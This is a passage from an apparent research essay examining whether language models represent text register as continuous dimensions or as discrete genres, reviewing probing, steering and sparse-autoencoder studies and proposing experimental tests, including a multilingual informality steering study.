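A broad or muddled output at the midpoint is ambiguous too. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that curve. They then steered activations from lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those from lists with a mean of 700, where both sets of lists had a standard deviation of 100. A coherent middle would have a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation, whereas an even mixture of the two curves would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Steering in a straight line brought the mean to 500 but made the spread far too wide.

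That result looks like evidence for two discrete states only because the straight line left the curve on which the model represents the mean. The model's representation of a mean of 500 lies on that curve between the other two, and steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. The same pattern appears outside numbers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that steering along curved paths smoothly changes a model's colour names and its descriptions of temperature. For register, a researcher would need to find out where real intermediate texts lie before choosing a midpoint to steer to.

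### Uncertainty can look like a continuum

A more serious difficulty is that discrete genres can produce continuous activations. Consider a text that begins "So what do we actually mean by entropy?" This could be a student talking to a friend, a lecturer, or the author of an article. A model that sorts texts into genres does best to keep a probability for each until it has read more, and to predict the next word $w$ by weighting the genres accordingly:

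$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_g p(g \mid x)\, p(w \mid g, x)$$

The genres are discrete here, but the probabilities $p(g \mid x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and they shift a little with every word.

These probabilities also imply a dimension score. If $\bar{D}_g$ is the mean score of genre $g$, the expected score of the text is

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid x] = \sum_g p(g \mid x)\, \bar{D}_g$$

Suppose the model gives 70% to conversation, which averages about 35 on Biber's first dimension, and 30% to academic prose, which averages about −15. The expected score is

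$$0.7 \times 35 + 0.3 \times (-15) = 24.5 - 4.5 = 20$$

Personal letters also average close to 20. A probe score of 20 from an activation might therefore mean that the model represents the text as moderately involved, like a letter, or as probably conversation but possibly academic prose.

A linear probe has no way of avoiding this. Suppose the genre probabilities can be read linearly from the activation, so that $p = Wh + c$, and let $\bar{D}$ be the list of genre means. Then

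$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid x] = \bar{D}^{\top} W h + \bar{D}^{\top} c$$

which is itself linear in $h$. The direction $W^{\top}\bar{D}$ predicts involvement, and predicts it by degrees, in a model that has no notion of involvement and knows only a list of genres. The researcher supplied the scale by choosing the targets for the regression.

Using several corpus dimensions at once makes a coincidental match less likely. With the genre means given earlier, the same 70/30 split implies scores of about −1.6 on Dimension 3 and −0.5 on Dimension 5, and a text that scores 20 on Dimension 1 might not have those scores. But if a model distinguishes dozens of genres, many different sets of genre probabilities would give the same few scores.

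### Genre probabilities in real activations

This difficulty would matter little if transformers did not store probabilities in a linear form, but there is good evidence that they can. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. A reader who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can still keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and the rule for updating it after token $x$ is

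$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One machine had three hidden states, so its belief states lie in a triangle, where they form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the method.

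For a second machine, different belief states often implied the same probabilities for the next token, but the transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between their representations, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%. The full arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers. A probe for genre probabilities could therefore fail at every individual layer even if the model represents them across several layers.

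These machines had three to five states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Natural language has far more hidden structure than an activation can hold, so Shai and colleagues expect any belief states in models trained on it to be compressed. Compression could make genres and dimensions harder to distinguish. If similar genres had to share directions, those directions might well resemble Biber's dimensions, which are also a compressed summary of 67 linguistic features.

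Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the experiment closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The eight states formed a ring, and the steering stayed in each state for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A linear probe on its activations recovered the correct probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the current state for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the steering worked.

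Jerpelea separates the model's estimate of which state is active from the arrangement of the states. Averaging the activations for each state placed the eight averages in a ring, in the right order. But the ring was partly an artefact, because an activation just after a switch still partly reflects the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea kept only the tokens before the first switch, the ring no longer appeared on the two main axes. A targeted search still found a plane that contained a ring and accounted for 38% of the variance between the states. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

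Register could easily produce the same artefact. News reports quote people, so the average activation for news may shift towards the average for conversation without the model treating the two genres as similar. The surviving ring also shows that discrete states can have an orderly arrangement. If genre averages lined up along Biber's first dimension, the model might still represent only discrete genres, arranged in that order.

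Only one of these studies examined a large model trained on natural text and found register by chance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B by direction, then searched for groups whose combined activity filled a simplex with three or more corners and found thirteen. A language model labelled the corners, and two of the groups seemed to concern register. One had corners for instructional text, promotional text and metadata, and the other had corners for conversational, formal-technical and structured text.

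Levinson then tested whether a text's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single SAE feature in the group. If the model were blending three genres, the full set of weights should be more informative than any one feature. Five of the thirteen groups passed in at least one part of the simplex, but neither register group did. For the first register group, position predicted better on none of 50 tokens near the corners and two of 50 in the interior. For the second, it predicted better on eight near the corners and none in the interior. Steering the first group also worked less well than steering three control groups of randomly chosen features.

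This is the closest we have to direct evidence on the simplex arrangement, and it counts mildly against that arrangement. Levinson suggests that groups that fail the test probably encode discrete distinctions that one SAE feature already captures. But a straight axis would also fail, because one feature can represent a position along a line. The search also excluded simplices with two corners, because they can't be distinguished from a line. The result covers one layer of one model, and the register labels are machine-generated summaries of what the texts had in common.

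The two accounts can also be combined, with a model representing a probability distribution over positions in a continuous space. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Stories in Space* and tested it on short stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate from 0 to 10 how well the story fitted a genre such as adventure. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted these ratings, rescaled to 0–1, with a typical error of 0.09. Genres that were closer together in the ratings were also closer together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.89.

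This is at best suggestive about register, because the prompt asked about a story's theme, and a tragic story and a cheerful one can share a register. The probes did nearly as well on an arbitrary collection of concepts, with an error of 0.11. The measure also has the original difficulty, because Bigelow and colleagues calculated each rating by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each. A rating of 7 might mean that the story was fairly adventurous, or that the model split its probability evenly between 4 and 10.

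### Telling the two accounts apart

Longer texts should help, since uncertainty about genre ought to shrink as evidence accumulates. For two genres $A$ and $B$, the log-odds after $n$ tokens are

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid x_{1:n})}{p(B \mid x_{1:n})} = \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x_t \mid A, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid B, x_{<t})}$$

A 70/30 split in favour of conversation gives log-odds of 0.85. If each token then adds 0.05 on average, the log-odds reach 5.85 after 100 tokens, the probability of conversation is 99.7%, and the expected score has risen from 20 to about 34.9. A text with a true score of 20 should stay near 20 however long it gets. Jerpelea estimates that the planted states, which were chosen to be hard to notice, supplied 0.05 to 0.1 per token. Real genres are probably much easier to recognise.

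On the discrete account, even a text that belongs to no genre would usually drift to a corner, because each token adds weight to whichever genre fits slightly better. But personal letters are an established genre, so a model could place them at their own corner and keep them there, with a score of 20 throughout. The test therefore needs intermediate texts that no familiar genre covers.

Changes of register within a text are the other complication. If the genre can switch at any moment, even an ideal observer never becomes certain, which is why Jerpelea's observer picked the right state for only 76% of tokens. Sarfati and colleagues found that when a list of numbers jumped from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too widely spread for about 300 tokens. An article that alternates between narration and quoted speech could keep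 a model's representation between two corners indefinitely, so a column that is mildly chatty throughout is a much better test.

The model's predictions offer another way to distinguish the accounts, though looking at one word at a time is not enough. Suppose that speakers in conversation contract "do not" 90% of the time and that academic writers never do. A 70/30 mixture contracts it 63% of the time, and so might a coherent middle register. The difference appears with two opportunities in the same continuation:

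| | Both contracted | One contracted | Neither contracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 mixture of genres | 57% | 13% | 31% |
| Coherent middle register | 40% | 47% | 14% |

The percentages are invented for illustration, and the second row assumes that the two choices are independent. Under a mixture, each continuation stays in one genre throughout. A researcher could sample a few hundred continuations of the same text and compute a dimension score for each. Two groups of scores, near 35 and −15, would indicate a mixture, and a single group around 20 would indicate a middle register. Letter writers also differ from one another, so the scores should vary somewhat in either case.

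The third difference concerns texts of the same genre, which a genre label alone can't tell apart. Texts that score above every genre mean are especially useful for testing this, because a weighted average of genre means can't exceed the highest one. If a probe correctly gives an unusually involved conversation a score of 50, above every genre mean, it must be using something other than probabilities over those genres.

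A defender of discrete genres can reply that the model's genres are finer than the researcher's. The model may distinguish gossip from arguments about money, for example, with a separate mean for each. But this reply can explain almost anything if the number of genres is unlimited, and thousands of tiny genres stored in order would effectively be a continuum. A more sensible test is whether a few continuous directions predict new texts better than a similar number of categories.

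### Designing a direct test

The obvious way to start would be to average a model's activations over each text and regress Biber's dimension scores on the averages, but this could succeed for an uninteresting reason. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, reviews a large body of evidence that networks mark tense, number and part of speech in a nearly discrete way. In one translation model, changing a single neuron turned a past-tense verb into the present. If some direction $\phi_j$ gives 1 for tokens with linguistic feature $j$ and 0 for all others, then

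$$\phi_j^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \phi_j^{\top} h_t$$

is simply the rate of that linguistic feature. Since dimension scores are built from such rates, the regression would recover them almost perfectly from a model that tagged each word and represented nothing about the text as a whole.

To avoid this, the researcher can predict the register of text that the model has not yet read. The model reads the first 500 tokens, and the probe uses only the activation at the last token to predict the dimension score of the next 2,000 words, which BiberPlus can compute. The probe has to predict that score better than the score of the first 500 tokens does, because computing the latter doesn't require a language model.

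Four predictions of the later score are worth comparing:

1. the mean for the text's genre
2. the expected score from a probe that estimates genre probabilities
3. a linear regression from the activation straight to the score
4. the score of the opening, together with its topic words

The second and third should use the same texts and the same layers. Joining several layers is sensible, given how Shai and colleagues' belief states were spread out. Success within genres can be measured by

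$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \hat{D}_i)^2}{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D}_{g(i)})^2}$$

where $\hat{D}_i$ is the prediction for text $i$ and $\bar{D}_{g(i)}$ is the mean for its genre. Guessing the genre mean scores zero, so anything above zero is information that the label lacks. The correlation between two halves of the later text, calculated within each genre, shows how much there is to predict.

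Topic needs to be controlled when the texts are collected. Ideally, the same people would write about the same subjects in every genre, such as emails, essays and memos. Gracheva's corpus comes close, although topic still varied within each register. Asking a language model to rewrite one text in several genres would be cheaper, but the rewrites would reflect that model's habits. Length is easier to control, by reading every activation at the same token position. Bigelow and colleagues found that activations also encode how far the model has got through a story, so this control is necessary.

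The researcher should also leave whole genres, such as personal letters, out of the probe's training. If letters have a separate corner, nothing in the training fixes their score, so it will probably be inaccurate. If involvement is an axis, the probe should place them near 20. Success would still be compatible with discrete genres in an orderly arrangement, as with Jerpelea's ring, so this part of the test measures whether the arrangement follows Biber's dimensions. The evidence on whether the representation is graded comes from the probe's success within genres.

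To check that the method would not find structure in anything, the researcher can repeat the analysis with texts randomly assigned to made-up genres, and again with an untrained network. If the direct regression then beats the genre probabilities within genres, on held-out texts and only in the trained model, the discrete account can hold only with finer genres. If the two do equally well, genre probabilities explain the result and there is no reason to posit dimensions. Either result could depend on text length, so the researcher should repeat the comparison after 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens and follow the texts that began between two genres.

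## What linear probes recover of each dimension

No published study has trained a probe to predict Biber's dimension scores from the activations of an unaltered language model. The closest precedent is *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020), which used linear regression probes to predict the values of 68 linguistic features of a sentence from each layer of BERT, an early transformer. The probes beat a simple baseline throughout and did well on parts of speech, verb inflection and syntax. But dimension scores describe texts far longer than a sentence, and the probes predicted only individual features. Alkiek and colleagues used Biber's own list of features, but they retrained a network to produce the feature values.

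The remaining evidence comes from probes for single linguistic features and for contrasts that partly overlap with a corpus dimension.

### Why a good score would prove little

A regression on averaged activations could recover dimension scores from a model that merely tags each word, which is why a direct test should predict text that the model has not yet read. The tagging need not even be accurate. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average activation, and suppose a linear rule recovers the standardised rate of each linguistic feature with some error $e_j$:

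$$z_j = a_j^{\top}\bar{h} + b_j + e_j$$

The weights in a dimension score are +1 and −1 in Biber's usual scoring, while *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the numerical weights that Biber published in 1988. With either set,

$$D_k = \sum_j w_{jk} z_j = \Big(\sum_j w_{jk}\, a_j\Big)^{\!\top}\bar{h} + \sum_j w_{jk} b_j + \sum_j w_{jk} e_j$$

The sum in brackets is a direction in activation space, and the regression will recover it even in a model that has nothing corresponding to involvement.

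The total is also easier to predict than its parts. Take $m$ linguistic features, reverse the sign of those that count negatively, and suppose that each pair then has correlation $\rho$. If a probe predicts each one with the same $R^2 = r$ and the errors are independent, then

$$R^2_D = 1 - \frac{1 - r}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $r = 0.5$, a score that sums 28 linguistic features with a correlation of 0.3 between them has an $R^2$ of about 0.95, compared with about 0.71 for six features with a correlation of 0.15. I made up these correlations, and real errors would probably be correlated too, which would lower both figures. But a probe should still do better on Dimension 1 than on persuasion, even if the model treats them identically, because Dimension 1 sums more features and those features are more closely correlated. Just by counting words, a probe could also explain more of the variance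 in Dimension 1 than the 84% that genre labels explain.

The assumption that rates are readable is realistic. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained probes to name the part of speech of each word in a mixed-genre corpus. The probes were 92% accurate on layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 88% accurate on the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before any layer runs. An embedding depends on the token alone, so the context added by thirty layers raised accuracy by four percentage points. Contractions and pronouns should be even easier to identify, since each category is a short list of forms.

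Some of that accuracy comes from memorisation. When Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random part of speech, the same at each occurrence, a probe still reached 54%. But how the probe recognises a noun hardly matters for counting nouns. The direct test therefore needs a baseline that runs the same regression on averaged embeddings. Only the improvement over that baseline can come from the model's processing of the text.

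### Stronger evidence than a good score

A probe can recover information from a model even when that information doesn't affect what the model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recovered syntax from 32 models with how well those models performed on tests of syntax, and the probes' success did not explain the models' performance.

A causal test would change the activations along the supposed involvement direction and count linguistic features in the output. Fitting the direction without some of those features would make the test more convincing. If a direction fitted only to pronouns and contractions also raised the rate of private verbs and *that*-deletion, this would show that the features are connected in the model. A stored genre label could have the same effect, so the test would show that the direction affects the output, but not that it represents a continuous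 scale.

Another approach is to reverse the regression and ask how much of the variation in activations register accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe. They predict activations from a set of known properties and measure the unexplained variance,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

One method predicts a model's activations from a set of properties, then drops one group of properties and measures how much the unexplained variance rises. The results can reverse the impression that ordinary probes give. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but dropping speaker identity raised the unexplained variance less than dropping the speech sounds did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, probes could still read speech sounds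 from the top layers, even though those sounds explained almost none of the variance there.

When this method is applied to register, adding dimension scores to a linear regression that already contains all 67 rates would gain nothing, because the scores are exact sums of those rates. A fairer comparison would be between Biber's six scores and the six combinations of rates that explain the most variance in the activations. If his scores explained nearly as much, the model's activations would vary with register in much the same space as the texts in his corpus. Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and speech models but did not study register, and they warn that larger groups of predictors tend to get more credit. The method also cannot establish causation.

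Grammar may explain some of the structure of activations in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) predicts how many independent directions the activations around a text excerpt spread out in. In the middle of the model (layer 16), measures of grammar and text structure predicted this number with an $R^2$ of 0.505, against 0.274 for the most frequent words. Near the bottom and top of the model, the grammar and text structure measures reached only about 0.26. But we can't tell from the number of directions whether any of them resembles a corpus dimension.

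### Involved production

The closest thing to a probe for involvement comes from research on gender. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used 427 requests people had typed to a chatbot for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added features that earlier research associates with women: hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The other, meant to resemble men's usage, had fewer hedges and tag questions, and more neutral adjectives and uses of "I". For a sailing instructor's cover letter, the first version included "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the text, while the second was an order to compose it.

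Van Koevering and Field then trained probes to distinguish the two versions from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over tokens. Accuracy was at chance (about 0.50) at layer 0, rose to 0.962 at layer 1 and 0.988 at layer 5, and stayed above 0.96 through the last layer.

The contrast only partly matches Biber's first dimension. Hedges and questions are typical of involved language. But Biber counts all first-person pronouns together, so replacing "I" with "we" leaves the dimension score unchanged, and extra adjectives before nouns would move it slightly towards the informational end. Van Koevering and Field also scored the two versions on a formality index that compares noun-like with verb-like words, and the scores differed by 15 points. The probe may therefore detect something close to involvement, or it may simply detect the word "maybe".

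The rewriting could have introduced differences besides hedging. Human raters gave the hedged versions an average realism score of 3.35 out of 5 and the direct versions 4.33, so the probe may partly be detecting overdone prose.

Because the probe sorts prompts into two classes, its accuracy does not show whether the model represents hedging as a matter of degree. A researcher could test this without new data, because the hedged prompts vary in how many hedges they contain. The test would use only those prompts and check whether the probe's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, rises with the number of hedges.

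The chance result at layer 0 is odd because an average of embeddings reflects which words a prompt contains. A probe should therefore detect "maybe" and "we" there, much as Bondielli and colleagues could recover parts of speech. The layer-0 figure may have come from a single token that was the same in every prompt, such as an end marker, which would produce this result. Whatever the reason, the jump at layer 1 is poor evidence that the model computes register in its first layer.

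Van Koevering and Field also looked for causal effects. They replaced the activations for a hedged prompt with those for its direct counterpart, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The change was largest in layers 0 to 7 and declined after that. But replacing activations at layer 0 amounts to replacing the prompt, and the effect there was about as large as at any other layer. The procedure transfers every difference between the two prompts, including length and choice of verb, so it can't isolate register.

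In the steering experiment, adding the direction at layer 5 during generation made the output hedge more at moderate strengths and become incoherent at high ones. These effects were judged by reading the output, not measured, so the result supports a causal effect of the direction on hedging but not on involvement as a whole.

Some of the information a probe can read in the same experiments seems to go unused. Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and a probe recovered the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy, but the name had almost no effect on the complexity or style of the replies. The wording of the request did affect them, and hedged prompts received plainer and less formal replies.

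### Degrees of style within academic prose

Regression probes can measure degree directly. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) trained them on averaged activations to predict countable properties of scholarly writing, using 10,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing. They were mainly interested in models that recognise whether two passages have the same author. Some compare one average vector per passage, and others compare passages token by token (late interaction). The table gives the best $R^2$ at any layer for the five properties the probes predicted best.

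| Linguistic feature | Model that averages | Late-interaction model | Model never trained on authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean word length | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| Rate of "we" | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Rate of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Rate of full stops | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.479 |
| Rate of colons | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.463 |

Word length and first-person pronouns count towards Dimension 1. Since every passage is academic, a label such as "academic prose" would explain none of this variation. These are the best available figures for graded information within a single broad genre. They don't rule out finer categories, because a mathematics paper and a history paper probably differ in word length and use of "we".

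The $R^2$ for "the" is surprisingly low, since a direction that marked every "the" perfectly would give a value close to 1. The limited number of training passages may account for some of the shortfall. In the calculation above, however, an $R^2$ of about 0.5 for each linguistic feature produced 0.95 for Dimension 1, so these mediocre probes could still combine into a very accurate probe for involvement.

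In a search for passages by the same author, models using late interaction achieved 49% recall in the top 20 results, compared with 12% for those using averaging. The probes had found the same stylistic information in both kinds of model, so a difference in available information cannot explain the gap.

Kulumba and colleagues then looked for the layers where authorship information starts to matter. They ran a passage by the wrong author through the model, replaced its activations at one layer with those of a passage by the right author, and checked whether the model now ranked the right one higher. It usually did from layer 10 in the averaging model, and from layers 15 or 16 in the models that compare parts of passages. Because the replacement carried over everything about the passage, as in the gender study, the result shows where the models combine authorship information but not whether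 word length or "we" is part of it.

Probing text that a model writes itself introduces another confound. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to write introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on the activations for the generated words identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy, although the two sets of texts did not differ significantly when compared sentence by sentence.

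Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model represents rhetorical differences that barely surface in its writing. A simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting the nationality named in the prompt, since attention can carry that word forward to every later token. A register probe would have the same problem if the prompt had asked for a sermon. Researchers could avoid it by feeding the finished text back to the model without the prompt. Jackson and colleagues did include one control worth copying, a classifier trained only on the words of the text, which shows how much a probe could achieve without the model.

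### Narrative concern

Biber's narrative dimension depends most on past-tense verbs, then on third-person pronouns. There are few such pronouns, so a probe's success on this dimension depends mainly on whether it can detect tense.

Linear probes can recover a word's inflection in nearly every model that anyone has tried. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, with probes that predicted the inflection of a single word, such as past tense or plural. In English, accuracy was between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. This was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than on a control task that gave each word form a random class, so memorising words explains only part of the accuracy. Results were similar in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and slightly lower in Turkish. Most errors involved rare forms.

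A regression for Dimension 2 would therefore probably succeed in almost any of these models, but it could confuse different uses of the same English form. "Heated" is a past tense in "she heated the samples" and a passive participle in "the samples were heated". Biber counts the first towards narrative and the second towards abstract style, so a probe that relied on the "-ed" ending would mix the two dimensions. Li and Subramani did not examine such shared forms separately.

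They also added steering vectors to turn, for example, a past-tense activation into an "-ing" activation. This worked in most models, but they measured success with their own probe, not in generated text. Moving an activation along the difference between two classes is almost bound to change a linear classifier's output, so the result is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

Past tense and storytelling do not always occur together. A present-tense novel tells a story but lacks past-tense verbs, the most important linguistic feature on Dimension 2, while the methods section of a laboratory report has many past-tense verbs and tells hardly any story. Comparing these texts would help test whether a model represents narrative separately from tense. A probe trained on Dimension 2 scores may well place the methods section closer to ordinary novels than it places the present-tense novel.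 If the model also represents narrative as such, another direction should group present-tense and past-tense novels together and leave out the methods section.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic et al., 2026) shows what such a direction might involve in a model that writes novels. Zierstek and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 public-domain books and fitted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to its activations. A language model read 3,600 samples of generated writing and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which they merged into 1,632 labels. They then searched for SAE features that were active where a label applied.

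The test for each candidate measured whether it made the model prefer a fitting next word, such as "conflict", to an alternative, such as "peace". The table gives the average effect in log-odds and the share of test passages that supported the prediction. A positive effect means that the candidate shifted the model's preference towards the fitting word.

| What the SAE feature or group responds to | Average effect | Passages in support |
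|---|---|---|
| Conflict with high stakes | +0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | +0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | +0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | +0.138 | 61% |
| Secrets and uncanny clues | +0.018 | 44% |
| Paragraphs that explain how a story develops | +0.016 | 53% |

An effect of 0.847 multiplies the odds of the fitting word by about 2.3. The effects in the last two rows are barely distinguishable from zero.

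All six concern plot content. None corresponds to past tense or third-person pronouns, but this is only weak evidence against a narrative dimension. A search that starts from descriptions of recurring patterns in stories will tend to find themes. Narrative grammar is also nearly constant in a collection of only fiction, so it would do little to distinguish one passage from another. The same search on a mixture of novels, contracts and recipes would be more likely to find a narrative dimension.

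### Persuasion and the remaining dimensions

Overt persuasion has the least evidence of the three dimensions that probes might most naturally target. Its markers include modals such as "will" and "must", suasive verbs such as "propose", and the word "if". These are few enough words that a probe should be able to estimate their rates, but none of the experiments above did so. A poor result would be hard to interpret because the scores are noisy in short texts.

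Persuasive intent and success in changing someone's mind are different training targets from Dimension 4, as the low scores of press reviews on that dimension illustrate. To separate purpose from grammar, a researcher could write the same charity appeal twice, once with "you should" and "if you give", and once as a plain account of one family's winter. The two versions should score similarly on a probe for persuasive purpose but differently on a probe for Dimension 4.

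For elaborated reference and abstract style, the evidence covers only scattered components. Kulumba and colleagues probed for discourse connectives, which overlap with Dimension 5 words such as "however" and "therefore". No connective was among the five properties their probes recovered best, the fifth of which had an $R^2$ of about 0.47. Time and place adverbials such as "now" and "here", which mark the situation-dependent end of Dimension 3, should be countable from the words. But counting them would not show whether the model registers what the dimension is meant to capture, that the reader has to be present to know which time and place they refer to.

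## Informal register as a direction shared across languages

Linguists have found a contrast between oral and literate language in nearly every language they have analysed. A model trained on many languages might represent that contrast once and use it in all of them, or it might learn a separate set of informal words for each. The most detailed test so far is a March 2026 study of slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a version of Google's open model Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions. The researchers found a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Steering the model along the average of those features' directions made its writing less formal in nine languages.

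This is good evidence that the model represents informality as something more general than particular words, but much weaker evidence that it represents informality on a continuous scale. Informality also overlaps only partly with Biber's first dimension.

### Words with two senses

An SAE feature that is active on "dude" might represent only that word. The researchers therefore chose words with both a slang sense and a literal one, such as "sick", which can mean excellent or ill. They collected 10,653 human-written sentences and used a language model to confirm which ones contained slang. The sentences cover 130 such words in English, but only 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian.

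Most of the literal sentences came from the same sources as the slang, such as film subtitles for English and social media for Russian. This keeps the style of the two groups similar, but it limits what the comparison can show. The groups differ more in the sense of one word, such as whether "sick" means ill, than in the register of the surrounding text.

The researchers then recorded which of the SAE's 131,072 features were active on the chosen word, and scored each one by

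$$\Delta_i = P(z_i > 0 \mid \text{slang}) - P(z_i > 0 \mid \text{literal})$$

where $z_i$ is the amount of SAE feature $i$ in the activation. The score counts how often an SAE feature is active and ignores how strongly, so it can't tell a switch from a dial. The table shows two SAE features from layer 20 that score well in all three languages.

| SAE feature | English: slang / literal | Hebrew: slang / literal | Russian: slang / literal | Average $\Delta$ |
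|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.7% / 1.3% | 33.6 points |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.3% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% | 31.6 points |

Both are rarely active on literal uses, but in Hebrew and Russian each is also inactive on most of the slang.

The shared core consists of the SAE features that rank in the top 100 for all three languages. Its size is unclear. The first version of the study lists nine features at layer 20, but elsewhere describes control sets of 20 features as matching the core in size. The latest version uses control sets of 10.

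The list of nine also can't be entirely right. It gives its top SAE feature an average score of 42.6 points, but the highest scores in English, Hebrew and Russian are 52.1, 22.0 and 42.0, which average only 38.7. It also omits SAE feature 93521, although the researchers treat it as one of the two main members of the core. These errors don't undermine the steering results below, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact membership of the core.

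Outside the core, much of the response to slang is specific to one language. This is consistent with *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which reports many SAE features that respond to a single language, mostly in the middle and later layers. These features identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

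### How similar the shared directions are

The three researchers describe the slang features as a geometrically coherent "island". They took 18 of these features from layer 20, some shared across languages and some specific to one or two, and measured the cosine similarity between their directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.069 among the slang features and 0.002 between slang features and random ones, a ratio of about 45.

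The ratio is so large mainly because its denominator is close to zero. A cosine of 0.069 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, so the slang features are nearly perpendicular to one another, and "island" suggests a tighter cluster than that. The similarity is still real, since random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, and an average over 153 pairs should be much closer to zero than that.

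This matters because the steering vector is an average. If $n$ directions of unit length have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, then the average cosine between each of them and their mean direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

For nine directions with $c = 0.069$, this is about 0.42, compared with 0.33 if the nine were exactly perpendicular. The core may be more tightly grouped than the full set of 18, which would raise the figure. The vector lies between several directions and is not closely aligned with any of them.

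SAE features 35440 and 93521 may cover somewhat different kinds of informality, judging by the words they promote. The top words for 35440 include "dudes", "guys", "fellas" and "homie", which are mostly names for people. Those for 93521 include "vibes", "swag", "coolest" and "awesome", which mostly express approval. Both lists contain "dope". A model could represent informality as a handful of such elements and still respond smoothly to their average.

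The pattern also changes with depth. At layer 9, 892 SAE features were active often enough to pass the researchers' threshold, and slang activated more of them than literal uses did. At layer 20, only 169 passed, slang activated fewer of them than literal uses did, and the shared core was more coherent. The researchers treat these differences as a description, not as evidence of a mechanism, which seems right with only two layers to compare.

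### Steering in nine languages

To build the steering vector, the researchers averaged the directions of the core SAE features and scaled the result to unit length. They added it to the activations at every generated token, using six strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). At each strength, the model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The exam results were", in each language. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and formality at layer 20.

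| Language | Helped to identify the core? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.70 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.74 |
| Russian | yes | −0.73 |
| German | no | −0.69 |
| Japanese | no | −0.75 |
| Hindi | no | −0.55 |
| Thai | no | −0.59 |
| Georgian | no | −0.35 |
| Amharic | no | −0.37 |

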